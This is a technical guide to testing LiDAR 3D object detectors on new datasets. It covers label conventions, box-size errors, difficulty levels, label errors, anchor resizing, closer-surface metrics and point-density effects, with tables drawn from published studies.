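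Running a detector on the raw scans and scoring it against those boxes would add a position error that depends on the vehicle's speed and the object's direction from the sensor. The reference time in ParisLuco3D is the middle of the scan, when the lasers point forward, so objects ahead hardly shift. Points directly behind are captured half a turn earlier or later, which shifts them by 0.7 m at 50 km/h. The Paris van averaged only 2.8 m/s, so they would shift by about 14 cm there, but on a faster road the error could be nearly as large as a 0.7 IoU threshold allows. A sign of this error is that scores fall as the test vehicle speeds up, even for parked cars.

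**Labelled field of view.** If the target dataset is labelled only in front of the vehicle, as KITTI and Zenseact are, every car the detector correctly finds to the side or behind counts as a false detection, which lowers the measured precision.

Wang and colleagues applied KITTI's restriction to all their datasets. They projected the eight corners of each 3D box into the front camera's image and discarded the object if all eight fell outside. They also discarded objects beyond 70 m. The tester has to apply the same filters to detections as to labels. If the vehicle needs to detect traffic all around it, a second score covering all directions is worth reporting, because the restricted score excludes cars approaching from behind.

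### Labels that follow different rules

Two annotation teams can label the same street differently and both be correct under their own instructions. Sometimes one dataset has no label for an object. KITTI, recorded in a city with trams, labels them, while Waymo's instructions exclude all rail vehicles. Winter and colleagues also found that nuScenes annotators label shop mannequins as adult pedestrians while Waymo's leave them out, so a detector that reports a mannequin as a pedestrian is correct under nuScenes' rules but not Waymo's.

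One dataset may also have coarser classes than the other. Waymo puts cars, trucks and buses into a single vehicle class, so a detector trained on it learns to report trucks as cars. When Wang and colleagues scored cars on the other datasets, each such truck counted as a false detection. Merging the target's classes to match the source prevents these errors from being counted, but the test then no longer measures whether the detector can tell a car from a truck.

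The most troublesome case is when datasets use the same class name for different things, which Sanchez and colleagues call label shift. The Ford F-series pickup is a car in Argoverse, a dataset from Miami and Pittsburgh, but nuScenes annotators labelled some of these pickups as trucks. In the PandaSet log, OpenPCDet maps pickups to cars. At an American site, the class assigned to pickups determines how the detector is scored on the country's best-selling vehicle.

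Bicycles cause a similar problem. KITTI's "cyclist" class means a person riding, and Waymo's annotators do not label parked bicycles. ParisLuco3D averages 6.4 bicycles per labelled scan, or about 4,800 boxes in its 750 labelled scans, compared with 0.3 per scan in nuScenes. A tester who maps "bicycle" to "cyclist" because the names are similar would add thousands of misses for objects the detector was never trained to find. Waymo's pedestrian boxes also leave out large carried objects, such as suitcases, so a detector trained on Waymo will draw boxes that are too small wherever the target's annotators included such objects.

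To avoid such conflicts, Sanchez and colleagues studied what nuScenes puts into each class, then labelled their Paris data with 11 fine classes that separate bicycles from bicyclists and scooters from their riders. They map these classes separately for each source dataset. Detectors trained on nuScenes are scored on seven classes and those trained on ONCE on five, so the two groups' mAP figures are averages over different sets of classes and should not be compared directly. A team labelling its own site can use the same approach with little extra work, because fine classes can be merged later with one line of code, while splitting coarse ones means labelling again.

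#### Tight and loose boxes

The KITTI and nuScenes annotators left side mirrors out of a car's box. Zenseact's included them on only some cars, according to Winter and colleagues. Waymo's rule is to include them, and the average widths are consistent with that. Wang and colleagues measured 2.11 m in Waymo's labels and 1.96 m in those of nuScenes, while the average car sold in the United States was 1.93 m wide.

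Box sizes taken from a publication need checking against the labels. Winter and colleagues give an average KITTI car size that matches, to the centimetre, the average Wang and colleagues report for cars sold in Germany, so it is probably a sales figure. Wang and colleagues measured an average car size of 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 m in KITTI's labels and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 m in Waymo's. Two boxes of these sizes with the same centre have a 3D IoU of 0.53 and a bird's-eye-view IoU of 0.62, whereas Winter and colleagues' sizes give a 3D IoU of 0.69. The difference in box size between the two datasets comes partly from the cars themselves and partly from the rule the annotators followed.

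#### Objects with few or no points

ParisLuco3D annotators kept boxes around objects even in scans where no pulse reaches them, such as a car parked behind a van that is visible in other scans from the same drive. This helps with tracking, but no detector can find an object without points, so Sanchez and colleagues score only boxes with more than five points and a centre within 50 m of the sensor.

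The minimum number of LiDAR points required in a true box can change the result more than the choice of detector. In Winter and colleagues' experiments, a PV-RCNN trained on nuScenes scored 35.5 for cars on nuScenes, and 70.6 after they removed true boxes with fewer than 50 points. The score for direct transfer from Waymo fell from 19.2 to 9.0, so the apparent gap grew from about 16 to 62. They do not explain the fall. Possibly the Waymo-trained detector still found some of the cars with few points, and these counted as false detections because their true boxes had been removed. To prevent this, the tester should mark such objects as "ignore", so that finding one neither raises nor lowers the score.

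### Replacing KITTI's difficulty levels

KITTI sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard by how much of the object is hidden, how much the image edge cuts off, and how tall it is in the camera image. An easy car must be at least 40 pixels tall, a moderate or hard one at least 25. The height in pixels is meant to stand for distance, but it also depends on the camera:

distance = focal length in pixels × real height / height in pixels

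An average KITTI car, 1.53 m high, appears 40 pixels tall at 27 m and 25 pixels tall at 43 m. With a camera whose focal length in pixels is twice as long, these distances double to 54 m and 86 m, so "easy" includes cars that would be too far away even for KITTI's hard level. Changing the camera would therefore change the detector's score, even though the camera has no effect on the LiDAR data.

Wang and colleagues replaced the pixel limits with distance limits of 30 m for easy objects and 70 m for moderate and hard ones. They kept the limits on how much of an object can be hidden or cut off, and estimated both amounts from the projected 3D boxes where a dataset doesn't label them. The change had a large effect on easy cars in every dataset except KITTI. The AP figures below are for detectors trained and tested on the same dataset.

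| Validation data | Share of cars rated easy, by pixels | Share rated easy, by distance | 3D AP on easy cars, by pixels | 3D AP on easy cars, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 20.4% | 20.4% | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| nuScenes | 38.3% | 18.4% | 21.3 | 38.1 |
| Waymo | 30.3% | 10.3% | 71.7 | 85.3 |

Under the pixel rule, two thirds of Waymo's "easy" cars were more than 30 m away. At the moderate level, KITTI's score falls from 74.7 to 68.9 because the new rule adds cars between 43 m and 70 m away. A tester comparing a result with published KITTI scores therefore has to know which rule produced them. At a site without a camera, distance and the number of points per object are enough to define the levels.

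### Errors in the labels themselves

Labels contain errors even when both datasets follow the same rules. Motion correction accounts for the test vehicle's movement but not for other traffic's. A car at 30 m/s travels 3 m during a 100 ms scan, and its points show where it was when the beam passed over it, which may not be the time of the label's timestamp. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) reports boxes up to 2.5 m out of place for this reason.

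Researchers took ten sequences each from Argoverse 2, the truck dataset MAN TruckScenes and a dataset of their own. For each moving object, they searched for a path that a real vehicle could drive and that fitted the LiDAR points once every point was moved to the label's reference time. The errors in the original boxes were mostly along the direction of travel and grew with speed. The boxes tended to be too far forward in Argoverse 2 and too far back in the other two datasets. A detector that learned to place boxes too far one way would score lower against labels shifted the other way, and the drop would look like a domain gap. A 0.8 m shift along the length of a 4.5 m car is enough to fail a 0.7 IoU threshold.

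Justo Miro and colleagues estimated the effect on scores by adding random errors, of the size they had measured, to Argoverse 2's validation labels. The AP of VoxelNeXt, a published detector, fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a bigger change than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best. This probably overstates the effect in ordinary city traffic, because they had picked the ten Argoverse 2 sequences with the fastest objects. Most public datasets lack the time of each point, so the check is hard to repeat on them. A team recording its own site should save these times and score parked and moving cars separately.

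A dataset may also lack boxes for some objects, but the evidence on this comes from camera images. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators search KITTI's training images again and draw boxes in the image, not in the point cloud. The number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. But the new count includes objects in KITTI's "don't care" regions, which the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled and which the benchmark ignores. Only 961 missing objects, equal to 2.4% of the original number, were at least 40 pixels tall and had a class on which the new annotators largely agreed.

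Penquitt and colleagues did not check any 3D boxes, but KITTI's label files give an object's image box and 3D box on the same line, so an object missing from one is probably missing from the other. The problem is small for nearby cars. Some "false" detections, however, will be distant or heavily hidden objects that nobody labelled, and the most confident ones are worth checking by hand. If the team corrects labels this way while comparing two detectors, it has to review the false detections of both, because reviewing only one detector's would give that detector an unfair advantage.

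### Checks before the first target score

The best test of a conversion is to run it on data for which the answer is known. The team writes KITTI's validation scans into the new format, loads them with the code it will use for the target, and scores a published detector. OpenPCDet offers a trained PointPillars model with a 3D AP of 77.28 for moderate KITTI cars. This figure uses 11 recall positions and KITTI's pixel-based levels, so the check has to use them too. A result more than a few tenths of a point away means that something in the pipeline is wrong. A matching result clears the shared code but not the settings specific to the target, such as the sensor height and the class mapping, which need checks of their own:

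1. Draw the boxes over about 20 target scans, from above and from the side. They should stand on the road, enclose the points and face the right way, including at junctions.
2. Measure the road height in source and target scans, shift the target, and only then crop. Count how many labelled objects lose points to the crop.
3. Compare histograms of intensity, or train without it.
4. Match the time covered by merged scans, and use the motion-corrected scans if the annotators did.
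5. Write down the class mapping, the labelled region, the maximum distance and the minimum number of points. Apply them to labels and detections alike, and mark excluded objects as "ignore".
6. Score the target labels as if they were detections. AP should be 100 for every class, and a lower figure means a fault in the mapping, the filters or the scoring code.
7. Run the converted pipeline on source data and recover the known score.

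## Reading the first score: missed objects and misplaced boxes

A low AP can mean that the detector missed the cars, or that it found them but drew inaccurate boxes. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, a car counts as undetected in either case. A detector that misses cars may need different training data or a better sensor, while one that draws boxes of the wrong size may need only a correction to box size. Wang and colleagues separated the two faults with a short series of tests, which any team with labelled target scans can repeat without retraining the detector.

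### Five datasets tested on one another

Wang and colleagues trained two detectors, PointRCNN and PIXOR, on each of five datasets and tested every trained copy on all five. The datasets were KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo, Argoverse and Lyft, which was recorded around Palo Alto, California. PIXOR works on a voxel grid, and they scored it only in bird's-eye view. The table gives PointRCNN's scores for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU of 0.7, with bird's-eye-view AP first and 3D AP second.

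| Tested on | Trained on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 80.6 / 68.9 | 56.6 / 31.4 | 39.8 / 10.7 | 61.1 / 34.3 | 45.8 / 13.2 |
| Argoverse | 44.9 / 22.3 | 69.9 / 44.2 | 56.6 / 17.1 | 62.5 / 35.3 | 64.4 / 29.8 |
| nuScenes | 26.2 / 8.3 | 27.6 / 11.8 | 40.7 / 21.2 | 33.6 / 12.3 | 28.9 / 13.7 |
| Lyft | 61.8 / 33.7 | 66.6 / 42.1 | 71.4 / 25.0 | 83.7 / 65.5 | 74.2 / 53.8 |
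| Waymo | 43.9 / 12.3 | 72.3 / 35.1 | 68.2 / 30.8 | 77.6 / 53.2 | 85.9 / 67.9 |

The paper's text quotes 45.2 and 11.9 as the moderate scores from KITTI to Waymo, but its own table lists those under easy cars.

When boxes are compared from above, detectors trained on KITTI score worst on every other dataset. Moving a detector between Lyft and Waymo, both American datasets, lowers 3D AP by 12 to 15 points, compared with 56 from KITTI to Waymo. The detector trained on nuScenes scores higher on Waymo (30.8) and Lyft (25.0) than on nuScenes (21.2). Wang and colleagues take this to mean that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training.

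Comparing the two scores in each cell helps distinguish missed objects from misplaced boxes. From KITTI to Waymo, the detector keeps about half of the reference's bird's-eye-view AP (43.9 out of 85.9) but less than a fifth of its 3D AP (12.3 out of 67.9). A missed car counts equally against both scores, so misses cannot explain why the 3D score falls so much further. Many boxes must overlap their cars enough when viewed from above, but not when height is included.

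PIXOR lost more accuracy than PointRCNN in many transfers. With boxes compared from above, PIXOR scored 23.4 from KITTI to Waymo and 10.0 from Waymo to KITTI, while PointRCNN scored 43.9 and 45.8. The cars were the same size for both detectors, so size alone cannot explain PIXOR's extra loss. Resampling the scans to a fixed number of points, as PointRCNN does, raised PIXOR's Waymo-to-KITTI score to 23.8 but lowered its KITTI-to-Waymo score to 14.8. Wang and colleagues ran the tests that follow only on PointRCNN, so a team using another design should expect different proportions.

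### Lowering the IoU threshold

Suppose a detector draws a box of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.56 m, about the size of an average KITTI car, around a car that measures 4.7 × 2.1 × 1.7 m. In the best case, the predicted box lies wholly inside the true one, and the IoU is then the smaller volume divided by the larger:

3D: (3.9 × 1.6 × 1.56) / (4.7 × 2.1 × 1.7) = 9.73 / 16.78 = 0.58

From above: (3.9 × 1.6) / (4.7 × 2.1) = 6.24 / 9.87 = 0.63

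The detector found the car, but its box fails in both views at a threshold of 0.7 and gets full credit at 0.5. Rescoring the same detections at lower thresholds therefore shows how much of the loss comes from poorly fitting boxes.

Wang and colleagues did this with KITTI as the target, using all five PointRCNN models and thresholds from 0 to 1. AP rose as soon as they lowered the threshold from 0.7 and levelled off below 0.4, where the detectors trained on other datasets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The Waymo-trained detector, which was 56 points behind at 0.7, had found KITTI's cars but misplaced the boxes.

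The reference detector has to be rescored in the same way, because a lower threshold raises every detector's AP. A team without a reference can still use the curve to estimate a minimum for recall. AP divided by 100 cannot exceed recall, so an AP of 80 at a threshold of 0.3 means that the detector found at least about 80% of the cars. A low AP at 0.3 may come from missed cars or from many false detections, so the team needs to count each separately.

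Some conversion errors, such as a misread box centre, also produce a recovery at low thresholds, so the conversion checks have to come first. The KITTI result is weak evidence about sparse targets, because KITTI's 64-beam scans put many points on each car, and Wang and colleagues show no such curve for nuScenes.

### Substituting the true sizes

A misplaced box can have the wrong centre, heading or size. To isolate the effect of size, Wang and colleagues gave every detection that overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2 that car's true length, width and height. They kept each box's heading and bottom centre, then scored the detections again at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The table shows the 3D AP for cars of moderate difficulty. "Native" is the detector trained on the target dataset.

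| Target | KITTI-trained, own sizes | KITTI-trained, true sizes | Native, own sizes | Native, true sizes | Gap before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 22.3 | 50.9 | 44.2 | 60.1 | 21.9 → 9.2 |
| nuScenes | 8.3 | 18.2 | 21.2 | 25.4 | 12.9 → 7.2 |
| Lyft | 33.7 | 54.3 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 31.8 → 12.6 |
| Waymo | 12.3 | 63.0 | 67.9 | 74.4 | 55.6 → 11.4 |

The native detector also gains from true sizes, so comparing 63.0 with 67.9 would understate the gap between it and the KITTI-trained detector. When both detectors use true sizes, the gap shrinks by 80% on Waymo and 44% on nuScenes, so size is by far the largest cause on Waymo. Even with perfect sizes, the native detector reaches only 25.4 on nuScenes, mostly because nuScenes scans are so sparse.

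Splitting the scores by distance shows where the rest of the loss occurs. These are the 3D scores for training on KITTI and testing on Waymo, including the more heavily hidden cars.

| Distance | KITTI-trained, own sizes | KITTI-trained, true sizes | Native, own sizes | Native, true sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 14.0 | 78.7 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| 30–50 m | 21.4 | 64.3 | 68.8 | 74.9 |
| 50–70 m | 12.0 | 31.2 | 41.1 | 45.2 |

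Before the substitution, the loss is greatest close to the vehicle, at 73 points, and wrong box sizes cause nearly all of it. In bird's-eye view, the KITTI-trained detector with true sizes scores 90.4 within 30 m, compared with 90.5 for the native detector. Beyond 50 m, the KITTI-trained detector still scores almost a third lower than the native one after the correction. Size can't explain this remaining loss, which probably comes from missed cars or badly placed centres. On nuScenes, true sizes halve the gap within 30 m, from 27.9 to 14.0 points. Between 30 and 50 m, the native detector scores only 4.1, which is too low to diagnose the gap.

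#### What the substitution can miss

The substitution keeps the predicted centre, but an error in size often moves the centre too. Take the 3.9 × 1.6 m box again and suppose that the detector has placed the corner nearest the sensor exactly right. Because the box is too small, its centre is 40 cm too close along the car's length and 25 cm off across its width. Giving this box the true size around the wrong centre makes it stick out at the near side and fall short at the far side. Its IoU is

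(4.3 × 1.85) / (2 × 9.87 − 4.3 × 1.85) = 7.96 / 11.79 = 0.67,

which still fails. If the nearest corner stays fixed and the box grows away from the sensor instead, the IoU is 1. A team can run both versions. If the second recovers much more than the first, the centres are wrong because the sizes are.

Both versions take each car's size from its label, so neither estimates what adaptation will achieve. A simpler correction, which adds the difference between the two datasets' average sizes to every predicted box, had mixed results. From KITTI to Waymo, it raised the bird's-eye-view AP from 43.9 to 69.1 but the 3D AP only from 12.3 to 13.1. From KITTI to Argoverse, 3D AP fell from 22.3 to 7.9. Wang and colleagues explain that the predicted sizes were already partway to the target's, so adding the full difference overcorrected them. Since the bird's-eye-view scores improved, the overcorrection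 was probably mainly in height. Retraining on source cars resized to the target's average works much better.

Plotting the predicted box sizes can show whether the detector still predicts boxes sized for the source data. When Wang and colleagues ran the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, its boxes were close in size to Waymo's, although the cars in KITTI were visibly smaller. A histogram comparing predicted lengths and widths with the true ones in the source and target data takes a few lines of code.

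A difference between datasets that is easy to detect is not necessarily the one that hurts the detector, so a team that measures only how different two sets of scans look may work on the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues trained one classifier to guess which dataset a car came from using its box size, and another using the LiDAR points inside the box. The classifier that used the points was almost always right, while the one that used sizes could reliably recognise only KITTI's cars. Yet correcting the sizes recovered most of the accuracy lost on Waymo.

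### Resizing the anchors

Eskandar and colleagues tested the size explanation another way, on newer detectors, by changing the anchor at test time. This raised the score of SECOND, trained on Waymo, from 16.4 to 66.8 on KITTI but only from 18.7 to 21.3 on nuScenes. They tuned each anchor on the target's own labels, so these scores are upper limits for resizing. The contrast is still useful for diagnosis. The trained weights did not change, so the network had already learned enough from Waymo to locate most KITTI cars.

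They published the steps of one search from Waymo to KITTI, from a run whose scores differ slightly from those above:

| Anchor (length × width × height) | Bird's-eye-view AP | 3D AP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.56 m, as in training | 52.8 | 11.1 |
| 3.6 × 1.6 × 1.56 m | 68.8 | 24.6 |
| 3.6 × 1.3 × 1.56 m | 82.5 | 65.0 |
| 3.6 × 1.3 × 1.50 m | 81.4 | 68.2 |

Reducing the width by 30 cm accounted for 40 of the 57 points gained. Part of that may be due to the order of the search, because it corrected the length before the width.

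The best anchor is narrower than almost any real car, which makes sense because SECOND predicts each dimension as a multiple of the anchor's. Waymo's cars average 2.11 m in width, so with a 1.6 m anchor the network learned to multiply by about 1.32. If it applies the same factor to a 1.3 m anchor, it predicts a width of 1.71 m, close to KITTI's average of 1.62 m. The best anchor therefore compensates for the learned scaling factor and is not a measurement of the local cars. From nuScenes to Waymo, where the target's cars are larger, the best anchors still had a slightly smaller volume than the training anchors, and the gain was only about 1 to 4 points.

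The search raised the scores of all seven anchor-based detectors by at least 30 points from Waymo to KITTI. From Waymo to nuScenes, six of them gained 3 points or less, while PointRCNN rose from 1.3 to 14.3. PointPillars did not improve from nuScenes to KITTI, scoring 0.04 before the search and 0.01 after it. A score that stays near zero whatever the anchor suggests a different fault, and the team should check the training run and the data conversion before attributing the score to differences between the cars.

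The diagnosis also applies mostly to cars. In a version of SECOND that Eskandar and colleagues trained on three classes, tuning the anchors raised KITTI scores from 9.9 to 65.7 for cars, from 41.4 to 46.1 for pedestrians and from 22.7 to 25.4 for cyclists. Pedestrians vary much less in size between the datasets, so a low pedestrian score usually has another cause.

### Finding the dimension that is wrong

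Bird's-eye-view AP ignores height, but it cannot tell an error in length from one in width. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, add two more views. They project the true and predicted boxes onto an upright plane and compute the IoU of the two rectangles. The side view shows the box from the test vehicle's side, and the front view shows it along the direction in which the vehicle points. For a car of length L and width W, turned by an angle θ from the test vehicle's direction, the rectangles' horizontal extents are

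side view: L |cos θ| + W |sin θ|

front view: W |cos θ| + L |sin θ|

For a car driving ahead in the same lane, the side view therefore tests length and height, and the front view tests width and height. For a car crossing the road, the side view tests width and height, and the front view tests length and height.

They also scored each dimension alone, at a threshold of 0.85. Two dimensions that each overlap by 0.85 give a rectangle with an IoU of about 0.72, so the threshold is roughly as strict as 0.7 for a whole view. The table gives their results for PV-RCNN on moderate cars.

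| Score | KITTI to KITTI | Waymo to KITTI | nuScenes to nuScenes | Waymo to nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 84.0 | 72.8 | 49.5 | 29.6 |
| Front view | 85.0 | 59.4 | 50.4 | 30.5 |
| Bird's-eye view | 81.7 | 55.9 | 51.7 | 32.7 |
| 3D | 70.5 | 18.9 | 37.3 | 21.2 |
| Length alone | 77.6 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 23.9 |
| Width alone | 75.5 | 13.3 | 47.4 | 28.9 |
| Height alone | 78.5 | 73.2 | 40.9 | 24.2 |

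From Waymo to KITTI, the scores fall furthest in the views that include width, and the score for width alone drops from 75.5 to 13.3. According to a caption in the paper, the side view scores lowest in most tests, but it isn't the lowest in the paper's KITTI results. On nuScenes, every score falls by 16 to 23 points and no dimension stands out. Missed cars would produce this pattern, since a missed car lowers all seven scores.

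Zhang and colleagues find the width result surprising, because the rear of a car usually faces the sensor and receives many points. They conclude that the detector repeats the widths it learned in training even when the points show a narrower car.

The threshold makes the dimensions look more different than they are. If a detector drew average Waymo boxes around average KITTI cars, the overlap would be 0.77 in width, 0.81 in length and 0.855 in height. Only height would pass the 0.85 threshold, and only narrowly. A good score for height therefore shows only that the error is below 15%, and that error still lowers the 3D IoU. In the earlier example of the small box inside the large one, correcting only the width raises the 3D IoU from 0.58 to 0.76, which passes the 0.7 threshold, while correcting only the length raises it to 0.699, which just fails.

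Much of the error in width may come from the labels. Wang and colleagues found that the average car sold in the United States is only 14 cm wider than the average car sold in Germany, while Waymo's boxes are 49 cm wider than KITTI's. The sales figures are newer than KITTI's 2011 recordings, but that is unlikely to explain the remaining 35 cm. Waymo's annotators include the mirrors, and KITTI's average box is 17 cm narrower than the average car sold in Germany. Wang and colleagues also resized KITTI's cars for retraining. The 3D AP on Waymo was 22.9 when they took the size difference from sales figures and 49.4 when they measured it in Waymo's labels.

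A team that finds a large width error should therefore measure some parked cars in the point cloud, or look up the widths of a few recognisable models, before deciding that local cars differ in width. If the boxes fit the car bodies and only the labels are wider, the detector is working correctly and the test needs a common labelling rule.

### When a wrong size matters on the road

IoU treats all parts of a box alike, but when a vehicle approaches a car from behind, the position of the car's rear matters most. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* that a detector used across domains should be judged mainly on the two sides of a car that face the sensor. These sides receive most of the points and are the ones the vehicle could hit.

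Their measure compares corners seen from above. It adds three distances: from the predicted nearest corner to the true nearest corner, and from each of the two neighbouring predicted corners to the true side on which it should lie. The sum, G, is in metres. To obtain an AP, they replace IoU with one of two scores:

closer-surfaces score = 1 / (1 + G)

penalised bird's-eye-view score = IoU from above / (1 + G)

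For example, the 3.9 × 1.6 m box has an IoU of 0.63 from above wherever it lies inside the car's 4.7 × 2.1 m true box, but its other scores depend on its position.

| Position of the small box | IoU from above | G | Closer-surfaces score | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest corners coincide | 0.63 | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Centres coincide | 0.63 | 1.12 m | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Farthest corners coincide | 0.63 | 2.24 m | 0.31 | 0.19 |

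In the first position, the detector places the near sides exactly right. In the last, the car begins 80 cm closer than the detector reports. The usual AP rejects all three boxes. The penalised score can never exceed the ordinary IoU, so at a threshold of 0.7 it would also reject the first box. The closer-surfaces score, or simply a histogram of G, is better for finding out whether a size error has moved the near sides. *CornerPoint3D* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) plots how altering a detector changes the distribution of G between 0 and 2 m. The histogram needs no threshold and gives errors in metres, which an engineer responsible for braking can use directly.

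The usual AP can also be too lenient. A box of exactly the right size that lies 70 cm too far away along the car's length has an IoU of 4.0 / 5.4, or 0.74. AP counts it as correct, although a vehicle braking behind that car would have 70 cm less room than the box indicates.

Zhang and colleagues even say that locating the closest surfaces is enough to avoid obstacles. That is reasonable when the vehicle is following a car or stopping behind one, and in those cases a fall in AP from 68 to 12 can make the detector look much more dangerous than it is. The claim is less convincing when the vehicle has to pass something. A Ford F-series pickup is at least 5.3 m long, so a detector that gives it the average KITTI length of 3.89 m leaves at least 1.4 m of it outside the box. A vehicle overtaking the pickup might pull back in too early. At a junction, the position of a crossing car's far end determines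 when the road is clear.

Boxes that are too large may make the vehicle stop where it could have driven through. A Waymo-trained detector that draws a 2.11 m wide box around a 1.62 m wide car in Karlsruhe adds about 25 cm on each side. In a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, that reduces the gap by up to half a metre. Errors in the box's centre can also cause problems, because tracking software often estimates speed from the centre's movement. If the detector's estimate of a car's length changes as more of the car comes into view, the centre shifts and a parked car can appear to move.

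The team should therefore choose its measure according to how the vehicle uses the boxes. For a shuttle that only follows traffic and stops for obstacles, errors in the near sides of the boxes and the number of missed objects matter most. For a vehicle that overtakes or drives between parked cars, the team also needs to measure errors in length and width in centimetres and record whether each dimension is too large or too small, since a box that is 30 cm too short has different consequences from one that is 30 cm too long.

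### Does the pattern hold for newer detectors?

In 2025, ordinary detectors still scored much lower in 3D than from above when tested on a new dataset. Malić and colleagues trained a standard Voxel R-CNN on Waymo and tested it on KITTI, where it scored 66.7 for cars from above and 19.3 in 3D, averaged over the three difficulty levels. With either of two augmentation methods, or a third that also adapts the detector during the test, the 3D score was between 17.6 and 20.2. The gap also appeared in TransFusion-L, a LiDAR detector with a transformer head, which scored 55.6 from above and 26.9 in 3D when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the same transfer.

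Malić and colleagues then changed only the input, giving the network a description of the local shape formed by the points in each voxel instead of their absolute coordinates. The scores on KITTI rose to 87.3 in bird's-eye view and 78.8 in 3D, without any target data or information about the size of German cars.

This complicates Wang and colleagues' 2020 explanation that a detector has to infer a car's far side from its training data and so repeats the sizes in that data. A detector that still drew average Waymo boxes around KITTI's cars would fail at 0.7 almost every time. The modified Voxel R-CNN must have drawn boxes much closer to the true sizes, although the scans showed no more of each car than before. The bias towards source sizes therefore seems to depend partly on the network's input, rather than being an unavoidable result of scanning only one side. Malić and colleagues did not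 substitute true sizes or score the dimensions separately, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from better sizes and how much from better positions.

A tester therefore has to repeat the size diagnosis for each detector, even on a familiar pair of datasets. From Waymo to nuScenes, the new input raised the bird's-eye-view score only from 31.2 to 32.1 and the 3D score only from 19.1 to 20.1, about as little as resizing the anchors did for most detectors.

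## Measuring sensitivity to point density

When a detector trained on Waymo is tested on nuScenes, correcting box sizes recovers little of the lost accuracy. The cars in the two datasets are nearly the same size, but nuScenes scans are much sparser. To measure how much a sparse sensor reduces accuracy, a tester can estimate how many points the sensor will return from a car, delete beams from existing scans to match, and run the detector again.

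### Points per object

Suppose the flat rear of a car, W metres wide and H metres high, faces the sensor at a range of R metres. It spans about W/R radians horizontally and H/R radians vertically. Dividing these angles by the sensor's horizontal and vertical steps, Δh and Δv, gives the number of columns and rows of points on the car. Their product is the number of points per object:

N = W × H / (R² × Δv × Δh)

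Both steps must be in radians. Sanchez and colleagues list vertical and horizontal steps of 0.4° and 0.08° for KITTI, and 1.33° and 0.32° for nuScenes. For a rear 1.7 m wide and 1.5 m high at 30 m, this gives

KITTI: 2.55 / (900 × 0.00698 × 0.00140) ≈ 290 points

nuScenes: 2.55 / (900 × 0.0232 × 0.00559) ≈ 22 points

The KITTI result is about double what it should be, because the published horizontal step is too fine for these recordings. Herzog and Dietmayer (2019), in *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images Using Labeled Data*, give about 2,083 columns per turn for KITTI, or a step of 0.17°, which puts 135 points on the car. A car in KITTI therefore returns about 6 times as many points as one in nuScenes, not 13 times as many.

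The number of points on a car falls with the square of the range, so a car in KITTI that returns 135 points at 30 m returns 34 at 60 m. It would have to be about 75 m away to return only 22, and common KITTI settings discard points beyond 69 m. Cars with so few points therefore appear in the detector's training data mainly when something partly hides them. Smaller road users return even fewer points. For example, a pedestrian 0.6 m wide and 1.7 m tall returns about 9 at 30 m in nuScenes.

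The formula assumes evenly spaced beams, but many newer sensors concentrate theirs near the horizon. For *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) mounted four sensors in turn on the same roadside bracket and had cars, e-bikes and bicycles pass each one. Their 80-beam sensor put 21 beams on a car at 40 m, while 80 evenly spaced beams over the same field of view would have put 7 on it. Their 128-beam sensor returned hardly any more points from the car than the 80-beam one, because its 48 extra beams all point above the horizon.

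*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) compares a real 128-beam sensor with simulated copies and reports a similar error. A copy with evenly spaced beams returned far too many points from a car within 30 m, and beyond that the count dropped too fast. Setting every beam to its true angle raised the similarity score for the car from 0.27 to 0.71, where 1 means identical average counts at every range.

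The formula is good enough for a first estimate. Once the team has labelled scans, it should count the points inside each box and plot the average against range in 1 m steps, as Degenstein and colleagues do. Dark paint, windows and partial occlusion lower the real counts, while a car seen from the side returns more points than one seen from behind.

### Two sensors on one vehicle

Switching to a sparser sensor can hurt a detector both because the sensor returns fewer points from each object and because it arranges them in a pattern absent from the detector's training data. Richter and colleagues, at Bosch, measured the two effects separately. They mounted 64-beam Hesai and 32-beam Velodyne sensors in alternating positions on one vehicle's roof, so both types recorded the same traffic. They drove 7,800 km through 33 cities in six European countries, by day and night and in good and bad weather.

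From these recordings they took about 13,100 frames with 432,000 labelled boxes. They trained one PIXOR-type network on each sensor's data, starting from the same random weights, and tested both networks on both sensors. They publish only percentage differences between pairs of tests, but chaining these differences puts all four tests on one scale. In this table, the lowest AP is set to 100.

| Trained on | Tested on | Relative AP | Points per object for 50% recall |
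|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 64 beams | 125 | 62 |
| 64 beams | 32 beams | 100 | 98 |
| 32 beams | 64 beams | 117 | 72 |
| 32 beams | 32 beams | 106 | 70 |

Both networks performed better when tested on the denser sensor. AP was 25% higher for the network trained on 64 beams and 11% higher for the one trained on 32. Each network scored 6% or 7% higher than the other on the sensor it was trained on, so training on the denser sensor gave no similar advantage.

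If a detector were trained on the 64-beam sensor and then used with the 32-beam one, its score would fall from 125 to 100. Labelling new data and retraining would raise the score only to 106. About three quarters of the loss therefore comes from the sensor being sparser, and adapting the detector to the new sensor's pattern would not recover that part.

Results by location around the vehicle support this reading. The sensors alternated on the roof, so objects in two opposite corners of the surrounding area received many more points from the 64-beam sensors. Testing with the denser sensor helped most in those corners. Matching the training sensor to the test sensor helped about equally everywhere, so that benefit does not seem to depend on the number of points.

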